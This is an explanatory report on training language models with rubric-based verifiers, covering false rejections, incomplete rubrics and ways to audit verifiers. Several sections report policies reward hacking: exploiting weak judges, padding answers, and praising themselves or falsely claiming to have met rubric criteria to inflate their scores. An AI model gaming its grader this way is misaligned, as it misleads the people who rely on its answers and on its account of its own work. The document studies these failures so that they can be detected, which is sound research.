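When a verifier rejects good work, the model loses opportunities to learn. Suppose 5% of a policy's outputs are good and the verifier never accepts a bad one. If the verifier accepts every good output, a group of 16 rollouts has a 56% chance of containing a rewarded output. If it rejects 40% of good outputs at random, the chance falls to 39%. The model learns nothing from the other groups because every rollout in them scores zero.

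This does the most harm on hard tasks, where good outputs are already rare. False rejections can also be more frequent on hard tasks. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. They also describe an audit of 226,000 rejected mathematics answers, 38.5% of which were correct. A model trained without repairing such errors scored 51.82, while one trained with the repairs scored 54.46.

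Systematic false rejection can also narrow the range of good outputs a model produces. In the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the model stopped using a formatting mark that the verifier rejected, then learned arithmetic almost as well as before. Losing the mark did little harm because the same sum can be written with or without it. But if a verifier rejected slide decks that save their recommendation for the end, the model could stop producing them, even though that order may be what persuades a hostile board.

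The repaired plant-closure rubric still penalises Deck C for its order. Deck C has a positive advantage only because Deck B is in the same group and scores even lower. As training makes decks like B rare, more groups will contain only decks like A and C. In a group with equal numbers of each, decks like A have an advantage of +1 and decks like C have an advantage of −1, so training on these groups discourages decks like C.

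Under the version with a penalty, Deck C scores 0.1 less than Deck A. In the idealised model of training, this small difference would reduce the ratio of decks like C to decks like A to about 17% of its original value by t = 18. An author who noticed the problem then could remove the rule about slide 2, but the policy would have to produce a deck like C before the corrected rubric could reward it.

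## What happened when models were trained on incomplete rubrics?

Several groups have trained language models on rubrics and measured the results, mostly with questions in medicine and science rather than slide decks. Their experiments give evidence of how much harm an incomplete rubric does in practice, which theorems about omitted qualities don't establish.

### What rubrics improved

Much of the case for rubrics comes from Gunjal and colleagues. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical questions and, in separate runs, about 20,000 science questions. Larger models wrote a rubric for each question after seeing a reference answer. For comparison, they trained other copies of Qwen2.5-7B with a judge that scored answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric. In some of these runs, the judge saw the reference answer.

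The medical models were tested on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, and the science models on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test. Compared with training using a judge that had neither a rubric nor a reference answer, the best rubric method produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. In this method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score, instead of marking each criterion separately and adding up the weights.

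A smaller experiment used 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training and 1,000 others for testing.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

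A rubric therefore helped even compared with a reference answer, though only slightly when its author hadn't seen one.

In the main HealthBench result, GPT-4o-mini gave the rewards during training and also graded the test answers, so any grading mistakes the policy had learned to exploit could have raised its test score too. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is more reliable evidence because each question has a correct answer.

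Gunjal and colleagues also tried removing the pitfalls from their rubrics, and the score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that pitfalls are hard to write because the author has to anticipate the model's mistakes. Another reason the score didn't change may be that they told the model writing the medical rubrics to begin each pitfall with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". A criterion that penalises an answer for not mentioning a risk is a presence criterion, so these pitfalls may have added few checks for faults.

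### Testing the verifier and the rubric separately

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) examined whether answers get better as their rubric scores rise. They also work at Scale AI, and Gunjal is one of them. The company could benefit from a finding that developers need better rubrics. But the study also found that training on rubrics made answers worse in some ways, which would not help sell rubrics.

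They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a public collection, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. They ran the training twice in each field, changing only the model that applied the rubric:

- The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini, the judge that Gunjal and colleagues had used. It agreed with a panel of stronger judges on 82.9% of criteria in medicine and 75.8% in science.
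- The strong verifier was GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the panel on 92.1% of criteria in both fields.

The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and took no part in training. When the panel and the training verifier apply the same rubric to the same answer, any difference between their scores comes from how they apply it. To look for faults in the rubric itself, the researchers also had the panel's models compare answers without seeing it.

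### Credit that the panel rejected

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the policy on 300 prompts that it hadn't trained on. They picked out the newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training verifier marked as met now but hadn't at the previous test. They then calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

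Suppose a policy's plant-closure deck newly gets credit for stating the closure cost (weight 3) and for naming three risks (weight 2). If all three panel judges find only two risks, the exploitation rate is 2/5, or 40%.

| Training run | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak verifier | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak verifier | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong verifier | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
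| Science, strong verifier | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the weak-verifier runs, most of the new credit was for things the panel couldn't find in the answers. The problem also occurred in larger policies. When trained on the medical prompts with the weak verifier, 14-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the model also began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

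The exploitation rate can rise even if the policy isn't getting better at fooling the verifier. Suppose the verifier gives 40 undeserved new credits at every test. If the policy also earns 60 deserved ones, the rate is 40%. If genuine progress slows and the policy earns only 20 deserved credits, the rate rises to 67% without any increase in undeserved credit.

The rewards give clearer evidence of a problem. In medicine, the weak verifier's reward kept rising to the end of training, while the panel's reward for the same policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The HealthBench score, graded by yet another model, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. Training against the weak verifier therefore improved the model at first, which supports the earlier results from Gunjal and colleagues, but continuing to train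 against it undid some of that improvement.

### Three kinds of judging error

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training verifier gave credit and the whole panel refused it. They had GPT-5.4 describe what went wrong in each case without mentioning the subject matter, then sorted the descriptions into three groups. The examples below apply these groups to the plant-closure deck.

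| Error | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the closure cost and its source, and the deck gives only the cost |
| Treating something implied as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | The deck describes heavy losses, and the judge credits it with recommending closure |
| Accepting something related but different | 29.4% | The criterion asks for the effect on the workforce, and the deck gives the number of employees |

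The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same for both. These proportions also barely changed during training or between medicine and science. A better verifier therefore seems to make the same kinds of mistake less often, which suggests that some rubric wordings are risky whichever verifier applies them. For example, 32.9% of all cases involved accepting an answer that met only one of two requirements joined by "and".

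### A signal for when to stop training

The panel is expensive to run at every test, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to tell when the policy had stopped improving. Their measure, the self-internalisation gap, uses only the policy's own probabilities. It takes four steps:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each test prompt.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token of each answer with the rubric still in the instructions.
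3. Remove the rubric and calculate the average log-probability of the same answer again.
4. Subtract the figure with the rubric from the figure without it, and average over all the answers.

The measure is normally negative, because answers written with the rubric are less likely without it. As it approaches zero, the policy is becoming more likely to write the same kind of answer without seeing the rubric. The measure depends on the model being able to follow a rubric it can see, which this model could do. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained model a score of 0.75 when the model had the rubric and 0.25 when it didn't. Training with the weak verifier never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38.

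In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the gap's best point came within 100 steps of the panel's. In the medical runs with the weak verifier, stopping at the gap's best point would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's reward across the three policy sizes, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training reward's highest point. The improvement is small, but using the gap requires no outside judge.

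However, the gap can't show that a rubric is incomplete, because it measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, including any errors in it. With the strong verifier, the gap kept improving until the end of training, and those were the runs in which the second problem appeared.

### Better with the rubric, worse without it

Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from before and after the medical training run that used the strong verifier. The panel of judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they compared the answers without it. The paper's detailed counts, which exclude ties, give 86% and 82%. Individually, the three judges preferred the untrained model on 68% to 73% of prompts.

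The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved. Overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science with the weak verifier, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 with the strong one, so a more accurate verifier prevented more than half of the drop. But even in science with the strong verifier, where the drop was smallest, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons on overall quality.

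### What the rubrics rewarded

To explain this, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 of the medical prompts. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. They attribute the imbalance to rubric writers finding it easier to list desirable content than faults. The plant-closure rubric was even more one-sided, since all four of its original criteria rewarded the deck for containing something.

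| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A feature of style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| A mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| No breach of a particular restriction | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
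| No factual errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

The largest gain was for safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer without knowing much about the question. Specific statements improved much less, although they carried almost half the weight. Overall, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

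The average answer also grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. The researchers compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), make more factual claims (0.44) and contain more incorrect claims (0.20). Meeting more absence criteria had almost no connection with length.

But meeting more presence criteria had no connection with the share of claims that were wrong (−0.01). This suggests that the answers contained more errors mainly because they contained more claims, not because each claim was more likely to be wrong. The extra errors are still a problem for readers, who could act on any of them. At the same error rate, a board that receives a deck with 60 claims instead of 20 may get three times as many wrong claims.

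### How strong is this evidence?

These correlations don't show that the imbalance caused the decline. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing for a causal link by changing the weights or adding absence criteria. They also ran each main combination of field and verifier only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

Every grader in the study was a language model. The researchers compared the panel's verdicts with those of medical and science experts on a separate set of answers. The panel's three members had F1 scores between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100, averaged over "met" and "not met" verdicts. The strong training verifier scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so it matched the experts about as well as the panel did. Some of the 15% to 28% of new credit that the panel rejected in the strong verifier's runs may therefore have been deserved.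 The weak verifier scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, which supports treating it as the worse judge.

The judges without the rubric were also given criteria. They were told to rate defined qualities, including conciseness, to pay special attention to factual errors, and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. This last rule is reasonable for medical advice, but it favours the untrained model's shorter answers. A general dislike of long answers could also have led the judges to rate them lower for factual correctness and relevance.

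The same training run looks better on HealthBench, where the score rose from 0.214 before training to 0.319 at step 350 and then levelled off. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria independently of the training rubrics. However, presence criteria also make up 76.1% of HealthBench's weight, so it may reward some of the same padding. When the judges without a rubric compared answers to HealthBench's own questions, their overall quality rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. Excluding ties, they preferred the untrained model on 57% of the questions.

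Across the results, training made the answers more complete and much longer. No human readers judged whether the answers became worse overall, which depends on how much a reader minds the length and the additional errors.

### Is the problem length, or adding up the criteria?

A later study, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), reproduced the main finding with different models and three runs of each method. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics from the same public collection and tested it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. One set has criteria specific to each conversation, and the other has criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral.

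| Reward used in training | Conversation-specific criteria | Physicians' agreed criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the maximum length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, each of which must be met in full | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Training on the usual weighted sum raised the first score and more than halved the second. The trained model responded to "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which required it not to bury the referral in a long answer.

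Limiting the length made answers 42% shorter but hardly improved the second score, so length alone doesn't explain the fall. The researchers blame the weighted sum, which lets a model make up for missing the most important decision by meeting several easy criteria. They checked this incentive before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming an additional relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. Deck D would benefit in the same way, because points for its tidy slides would help make up for its missing recommendation.

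Changing only how the criteria were combined, not their wording, recovered 32% to 38% of the loss. Because nothing else changed, this is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be. It also fits the results from Gunjal and colleagues, whose best method gave one overall score. Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a weighted sum, so their results may overstate the harm from rubrics used in other ways.

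Most of the loss remained, however. The researchers attribute it to adding scores across groups, which lets an answer make up for failing one group by meeting another. But when they merged all the groups into one, leaving nothing to add, the second score was still only 36.9. Something else must be responsible for much of the fall, and criteria missing from the rubric are a plausible cause. Grouping also has a drawback, because it creates more compound requirements, the kind that judges most often accept when they are only partly met.

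The harm doesn't appear in every kind of task. Two judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model in writing and usually preferred it in dialogue. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of comparisons and the other in 90%. This disagreement is a reason for caution about any result that depends on such judges.

Rubric training can sometimes teach a model to meet more criteria with shorter answers. *Autorubric* (2026) describes an instruction-following experiment on 402 prompts, with an average of 7.4 expert-chosen criteria each. The model trained on 321 of the prompts. On the other 81, its rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while its answers became 33% shorter. This evidence is limited, because the gain is small and the researchers used the same 81 prompts to choose the best version of the model.

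### Answers that praise themselves

A policy can also raise its score by telling the judge that its answer is good. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) encountered this in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* while training a model on creative and emotional tasks with a collection of more than 10,000 rubrics. In early runs, the model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. The researchers looked for recurring patterns in answers with unusually high rewards.

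They then built a filter for two of these patterns: praise for the user's question at the start of an answer, and praise for the answer itself, such as "The following content is a well-structured and comprehensive response." An answer with either pattern received a reward of zero, so the model couldn't offset the penalty with points earned elsewhere, as it could have with a deduction in a weighted sum.

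Huang, Zhuang and colleagues report that the filter prevented sudden jumps in reward and let them train for longer, but they give no before-and-after figures. Their final model improved by an average of 5.2 points over seven benchmarks, though that gain reflects the whole method. The filter also wrongly rejects some good answers, because even an excellent one that begins "This is a great question" gets no reward. It covers only the two patterns the researchers had already found.

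The problem persisted in *OPD Before RL* (2026), where a model trained on rubrics increasingly claimed to have met them even when the required derivation or explanation was missing. By step 600, all eight answers to a prompt got full marks 41.2% of the time, so the rubric could not tell them apart. To measure how much the claims had inflated the scores, the researchers had a judge regrade the answers and quote the text that supported each verdict.

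Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of rewarding self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench with an ordinary judge, then repeated the training with a bonus of 0.5 for any answer that praised itself. The model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after ordinary training and 36.1 after training with the bonus. The researchers chose the size of the bonus, so the experiment shows that a judge's bias toward self-praise can do serious harm, but not how much harm it usually does.

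Self-praise can also take a long time to appear. When Wang and colleagues trained the model to follow instructions, it began exploiting a bonus for certain words at about step 116, but a bonus for self-praise only at about step 478. A developer who inspected only the first 400 steps would probably have missed the self-praise. Wang's team suggests that a policy starts exploiting a bonus sooner when the rewarded behaviour already tends to occur in good answers. Early in training, self-praise was less common in good answers than in bad ones.

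## How can the gaps in a verifier be found?

To find a verifier's gaps before a policy exposes them, a developer can give the verifier outputs of known quality and check whether its scores reflect that quality.

The easiest output to test a verifier on is a reference answer, which an expert considers correct. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes this check on 603 verifiers at Scale AI, which were programs written by coding models to inspect an AI agent's finished work. All 603 gave the reference answer full marks, but so would a program that gave full marks to everything. The programs also agreed with Scale AI's judge model on 99.5% of the items that the judge had passed, which again shows little about how they treat bad work.

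### Falsifying one number

Corruption testing means damaging a good output on purpose and checking that its score falls. Shi and colleagues did this with the finished documents for 38 tasks by changing the most important number in each, an error that would make the document useless in real life.

None of the 38 verifiers failed the falsified document. Twenty-five gave it full marks, and the other 13 detected the wrong number but lowered the score by only 0.4% to 10.7% because they averaged that check with many others.

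The 25 verifiers had no check that would catch the change, while the 13 had one with too little influence on the score. If a rubric has 25 equally weighted criteria, getting the closure cost wrong lowers the score by 4%. That can still matter in GRPO if the rollouts otherwise score the same. But a deck with the wrong cost will outscore one with the right cost if it meets two minor criteria that the other misses.

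Scale AI uses the audit to promote its way of building verifiers, but the faulty verifiers were its own, so it has little reason to exaggerate their faults. Shi and colleagues don't explain how they chose the 38 tasks. If they chose them at random, the result would suggest that fewer than about 8% of similar verifiers would fail such a document.

### Hard gates

To prevent dilution, Shi and colleagues recommend hard gates, which are pass-or-fail checks on the facts that matter most. If an output fails a gate, the whole output fails. If it passes, the other criteria give partial credit. In its simplest form,

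score = gate (0 or 1) × share of the remaining weight earned

For the plant closure, a gate against invented figures would give Deck B a score of 0 and leave Decks A and C at 0.8 and 0.7. The advantages would be +0.84 for Deck A, −1.40 for Deck B and +0.56 for Deck C. Deck C's advantage would be higher than with the 5-point penalty, and the author wouldn't have to choose a penalty size.

A gate also increases the effect of the judge's mistakes on the score. The fallible judge in the earlier example passed only 30% of decks with 60 sound claims, so a gate that relied on it would give the other 70% a zero. Gates work better for facts that a program can compare with a known value, such as the closure cost.

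When every rollout in a group fails the gate, the model learns nothing. Shi and colleagues make a similar objection to a task in OSWorld 2.0. The agent has to read emails, find an approval letter among decoys, and compile a checklist across ten files. The verifier compares the result with one reference file and scores it 0 or 1. A leading model scored 0, while two weaker models scored 1. The leading model's score may be correct, but it doesn't show whether the model made one mistake or did nothing useful.

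### Blank files, valid alternatives and invisible charts

Another test is to submit no work. Shi and colleagues report that a blank template or an unedited file can score more than 80% when the checks are weak, although they don't say how many verifiers had this problem.

Suppose a verifier for an editing task has ten equally weighted checks. Two confirm that the agent made the requested changes, and eight confirm that it left everything else alone. An unedited file scores 0.8. An agent that makes both changes but accidentally alters three other things scores 0.7, so training would favour doing nothing.

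A developer can look for false rejections by submitting good work that differs from the reference. In another OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent has to schedule a meeting using email and a calendar. According to Shi and colleagues, an agent that schedules it by a slightly different route, or with a small difference in formatting or timing, scores zero, the same as an agent that never tried. Xin's rewritten mathematics answers were a systematic version of this test. For slide decks, a developer could move the recommendation to the end or replace a chart with a table, have an expert confirm that the deck is still good, and check that its score hasn't fallen.

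Sometimes a judge gives a wrong score because it doesn't receive the whole answer. A judge at Scale AI gave a reference answer for a financial memo only 0.5 because the software that prepared the memo for grading had extracted the text and tables but left out the charts. After the developers added a vision model for the charts, the score rose to 0.98. The repaired system also gave 0.35 to another model's memo, in which a chart showed a loss as a gain.

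The judge gave the memo credit for the missing charts while stating that it couldn't verify their data. The memo must therefore have lost marks on other items, and Shi and colleagues don't explain those losses. Grading good work can't expose this kind of false acceptance, because a good memo deserves the credit. A developer would have to falsify a chart and see whether the score changed.

Grading the same output repeatedly reveals random error. Scale AI's judge gave three identical copies of one output scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. If these were three rollouts in a GRPO group, their advantages would be about −1.36, +0.34 and +1.02, despite being identical. Shi and colleagues suggest using programs to check items such as counts and formats, and keeping the judge for matters of opinion.

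### Code that passes its tests but isn't good enough

Developers can only plant faults they have thought of, but experts who review a model's real work may notice faults that nobody had thought to test for. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared expert code reviews with automatic test results.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 attempts by hand and found that all needed more work before a project could accept them. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests. Of these four, one had a fault in its core functionality, all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four.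 Four attempts are too few to estimate how common these faults are, and METR's reviewers weren't maintainers of the projects.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a larger study, in which four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 pull requests (PRs, or proposed code changes) that five models had written for 95 problems. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each change. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human developers that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them.

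METR adjusts for this strictness by dividing each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% approval rate gets an adjusted score of 50%. The models' adjusted scores were on average 24.2 percentage points lower than their test scores. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the original fault or broke other code. Others worked but were too long or ignored the project's standards.

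All changes that pass the tests get the same score, so a policy trained on those tests gets the same reward for a passing change whether or not maintainers would accept it. The difference is also large in METR's estimates of the length of task that a model can complete half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate is about 50 minutes if success means passing the tests and 8 minutes if it means being accepted by maintainers. These figures are less certain because the benchmark covers a narrow range of task lengths.

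Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the newest model in the study, and later models may do better. The models also had only one attempt, without the feedback a human developer would usually get. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems.

Experts approved 68% of the human work, so one expert's rejection doesn't prove that a verifier has a gap. The reasons for rejection are more useful. If maintainers keep rejecting code because it doesn't follow a project's standards, the verifier's developer can consider adding a criterion for those standards.

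The study is less informative about false rejections, because the maintainers mostly reviewed changes that had passed. In a small check of changes that had failed, they found that the tests had rejected valid work on one problem out of 27. That rate is lower than in OpenAI's audit, which found flawed tests in about 16% of the same benchmark, but the true rate could easily be that high, because METR used only 27 problems and didn't choose them at random.

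### Comparing scores on ten rollouts

Mercor tests its rubrics with a process it calls trajectory analysis. In the Sequoia Capital talk, Foody said the company takes ten rollouts from the model it wants to improve and scores them. Automated systems and human reviewers then check whether the scores fit the goals of the task. Mercor sometimes also asks people which outputs they prefer and compares their answers with the scores. Foody didn't say how many gaps this process finds.

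Ten rollouts form 45 pairs, so a developer can count how often the rubric gives a higher score to the output an expert prefers. The scores won't always match the expert's preferences, since even the experts in GDPval often disagreed with each other. The most informative pairs are those where several experts prefer the same output but the rubric doesn't score it higher.

Ten rollouts will usually miss rare mistakes. A mistake that occurs in 1% of outputs has about a 10% chance of appearing in ten rollouts. The bad form that took over in the idealised model of training began at 0.1%, so it would have about a 1% chance. Ten rollouts on each of 100 tasks would raise the chance of seeing it to 63%, but only if the same mistake can occur in every task.

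Neither the exploitation rate nor the self-internalisation gap can reveal a missing criterion, because both take the rubric as given.

### Faults in the rubric's text

A developer can find some gaps just by reading the rubric. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe nine kinds of fault to look for. They work at Snorkel AI, another company that sells training data. The examples below apply their list to the plant closure.

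| Fault | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | Uses a vague term without explaining it | "The deck looks professional" |
| Ungrounded verification | Asks the judge to check a fact without a way to do so | "States the correct closure cost", with no figure supplied |
| Non-atomic | Combines several requirements in one criterion | "Gives the closure cost, its source and three risks" |
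| Missing criteria | Omits something the brief requires | Nothing checks that there are ten slides |
| Rigid | Demands more than the brief does | "Gives its recommendation by slide 2" |
| Redundant | Gives credit for the same thing twice | "States the closure cost" and "says what closure would cost" |
| Hackable | Rewards something that is easy to inflate | "Contains at least 20 statistics" |
| Misaligned | Grades a different task | "Proposes an advertising campaign" |
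| Miscalibrated weighting | Gives minor points too much weight | 5 points for a chart and 1 for a recommendation |

The original rubric for the plant closure has several of these faults. It's rigid about slide 2, and its criterion on the closure cost is ungrounded unless the author gives the judge the figure. Shi and colleagues found a redundant rubric for a task that required a spreadsheet, a report and a slide deck. The rubric scored the same figures in all three, so one correct answer earned credit several times.

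A reviewer can find missing criteria by listing what the brief requires and checking the rubric for each item. This would quickly show that the rubric has no criterion for the number of slides. It would show that the rubric also lacks a criterion against invented figures only if the reviewer thought to list that as a requirement.

Aich and colleagues also propose ways to measure these faults. For each task, GPT-5.5 makes up a panel of five experts, who vote on whether each criterion is essential. The result is a content validity ratio, a measure borrowed from educational testing:

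content validity ratio = (votes for essential − half the panel) / half the panel

The ratio runs from −1 to 1, so four votes out of five give 0.6. In 10 of 48 rubrics written by human experts, the less essential criteria tended to have more weight. The rubric writers may have chosen poor weights, or the simulated experts may have misunderstood the work.

Another measure is the share of the score an output can keep if it fails one essential criterion and meets all the others. Across 60 rubrics written by human experts, an output that failed only the essential criterion with the least weight could keep 95% of the score on average. This helps explain the small penalties in Scale AI's audit. With equal weights, an output that fails one criterion loses 5% of the score in a rubric of 20 criteria but only 2% in a rubric of 50. Adding criteria therefore reduces the effect of each existing one, unless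 the rubric's author uses gates for the important ones.

To test whether such measures could identify faults, Aich and colleagues damaged the 60 rubrics in known ways, producing 720 faulty versions. A statistical classifier using 17 measures identified the type of damage with 75.0% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56.7% when asked to name the fault directly.

This comparison favours the classifier, which used the changes from each original rubric to its damaged version. Opus was given only one version, as a developer checking a new rubric would be. Even allowing for this, Opus is a poor substitute for careful review. It labelled only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound and missed all 60 cases of ungrounded verification.

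The measures can also be misleading. Combining several criteria into one makes a rubric worse, but it raised the average relevance score because each combined criterion covers more of the task. Using that score to train a model to write rubrics would encourage the model to combine criteria.

### Estimating how many faults remain unseen

Aich and colleagues built their list by having experts criticise 85 rubrics over four rounds. They stopped when the experts agreed that more rubrics weren't revealing new kinds of fault. The Good–Turing estimate can help developers decide when to stop collecting faults in slide decks.

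Suppose reviewers examine 25 decks and record 60 faults, counting each kind of fault at most once per deck. The faults belong to 20 kinds, 12 of which appeared only once. The estimate is

chance that the next fault is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen once / faults recorded = 12 / 60 = 20%

This works because the next fault that reviewers find is in much the same position as one of the 60 set aside at random. The fault set aside has a 12 in 60 chance of being the only one of its kind, in which case the other 59 would include none like it. The next fault therefore has about the same chance of being a new kind.

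Alan Turing devised the method while breaking Enigma codes, and ecologists use it to estimate how much of an area's wildlife they have missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies it to fuzzing, which tests software by automatically generating huge numbers of inputs. Böhme treats each kind of behaviour in the software as a species, so behaviours seen only once help estimate how much remains undiscovered.

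A related formula from ecology gives a minimum for the total number of kinds. If four kinds of fault appeared exactly twice, it is

kinds seen + (kinds seen once)² / (2 × kinds seen twice) = 20 + 144 / 8 = 38

On this estimate, the reviewers have missed at least 18 kinds of fault, nearly half the total. Most would be rare, since unseen kinds should make up only about 20% of future faults. Both figures are rough because the sample is so small. Böhme cites a proof that the mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimate is less than 1 divided by the number of observations. For 60 observations, the typical error could therefore be up to 13 percentage points.

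The 20% also applies to the next fault, not the next deck. The expected number of new kinds in the next deck is 12/25, or 0.48. The chance that the deck contains any new kind is lower than 0.48 if new kinds tend to appear together. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) instead count the samples that contain at least one kind seen in no other sample. If the 12 kinds came from nine decks, the chance that the next deck contains something new would be 9/25, or 36%. In tests on eight programs, this method's median error was a fifth of the standard method's.

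These methods all assume that the chance of each kind of fault stays the same. Many fuzzers break this assumption because they save inputs that reveal something new and generate variations on them. In Böhme's experiments, the resulting estimation error shrank as discoveries slowed. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that standard estimates substantially understate the remaining risk for such fuzzers. The chance of finding a particular fault rises over time, so an engineer who relied on the estimates could stop testing far too early. The paper introduces new estimators for this situation, but they are designed for fuzzing rather than for training a model.

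Training a policy breaks the assumption in a more harmful way, because it increases the frequency of faults that the verifier rewards. In the idealised model, a reviewer who checked 60 outputs before training would have a 94% chance of missing the bad form that later took over. The Good–Turing estimate could be accurate for those outputs and still not predict what the policy would produce after training.

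Taking new samples during training would help, but only with faults that the reviewers notice. If they mistake an invented forecast for a real one, they won't count it as a fault, however often it appears.

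## Who should write the criteria, and can they be updated during training?

In the Sequoia Capital talk, Foody argued that human experts are needed to write criteria for the gaps reviewers notice. If a developer wants to improve Anthropic's model Fable, he said, Fable can't reliably write criteria for its own mistakes: "It might get half of them right and half wrong." He called that much noise unworkable for training, but gave no measurement to support the estimate of half.

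Foody also made exceptions for some coding tasks, which models can write, and for a form of distillation in which a weak model learns from tasks that a stronger one has written. Mercor's own experts work with an AI assistant. So the dispute is about how much of the job models can do.

### Results from expert rubrics

Foody's main evidence is a training run on GLM 4.7, a Chinese open-weight model. Mercor trained it on 1,800 expert-written tasks, using about $500,000 of computing, and its score on corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. He said the improvement carried over to GDPval and to another Mercor benchmark. But he didn't describe a second run with model-written rubrics, so the result shows that training on these tasks helped, but not whether experts had to write the rubrics.

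Surge AI, which also sells expert-written data, makes a similar case in more detail. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 training prompts for work such as business writing and scheduling, each with 10 to 40 criteria. Before writing any criteria, the experts read several models' answers and restated the user's intention in their own words.

Experts also test each criterion on the judge. The expert grades a reference answer by hand and checks that the judge gives the same verdict, then edits the answer so that the correct verdict flips and checks that the judge's verdict flips too. One criterion told the judge to reject alliteration in a poem, and the judge flagged "his heart", so the expert had to define alliteration more carefully. This procedure catches ambiguous wording but doesn't reveal missing criteria.

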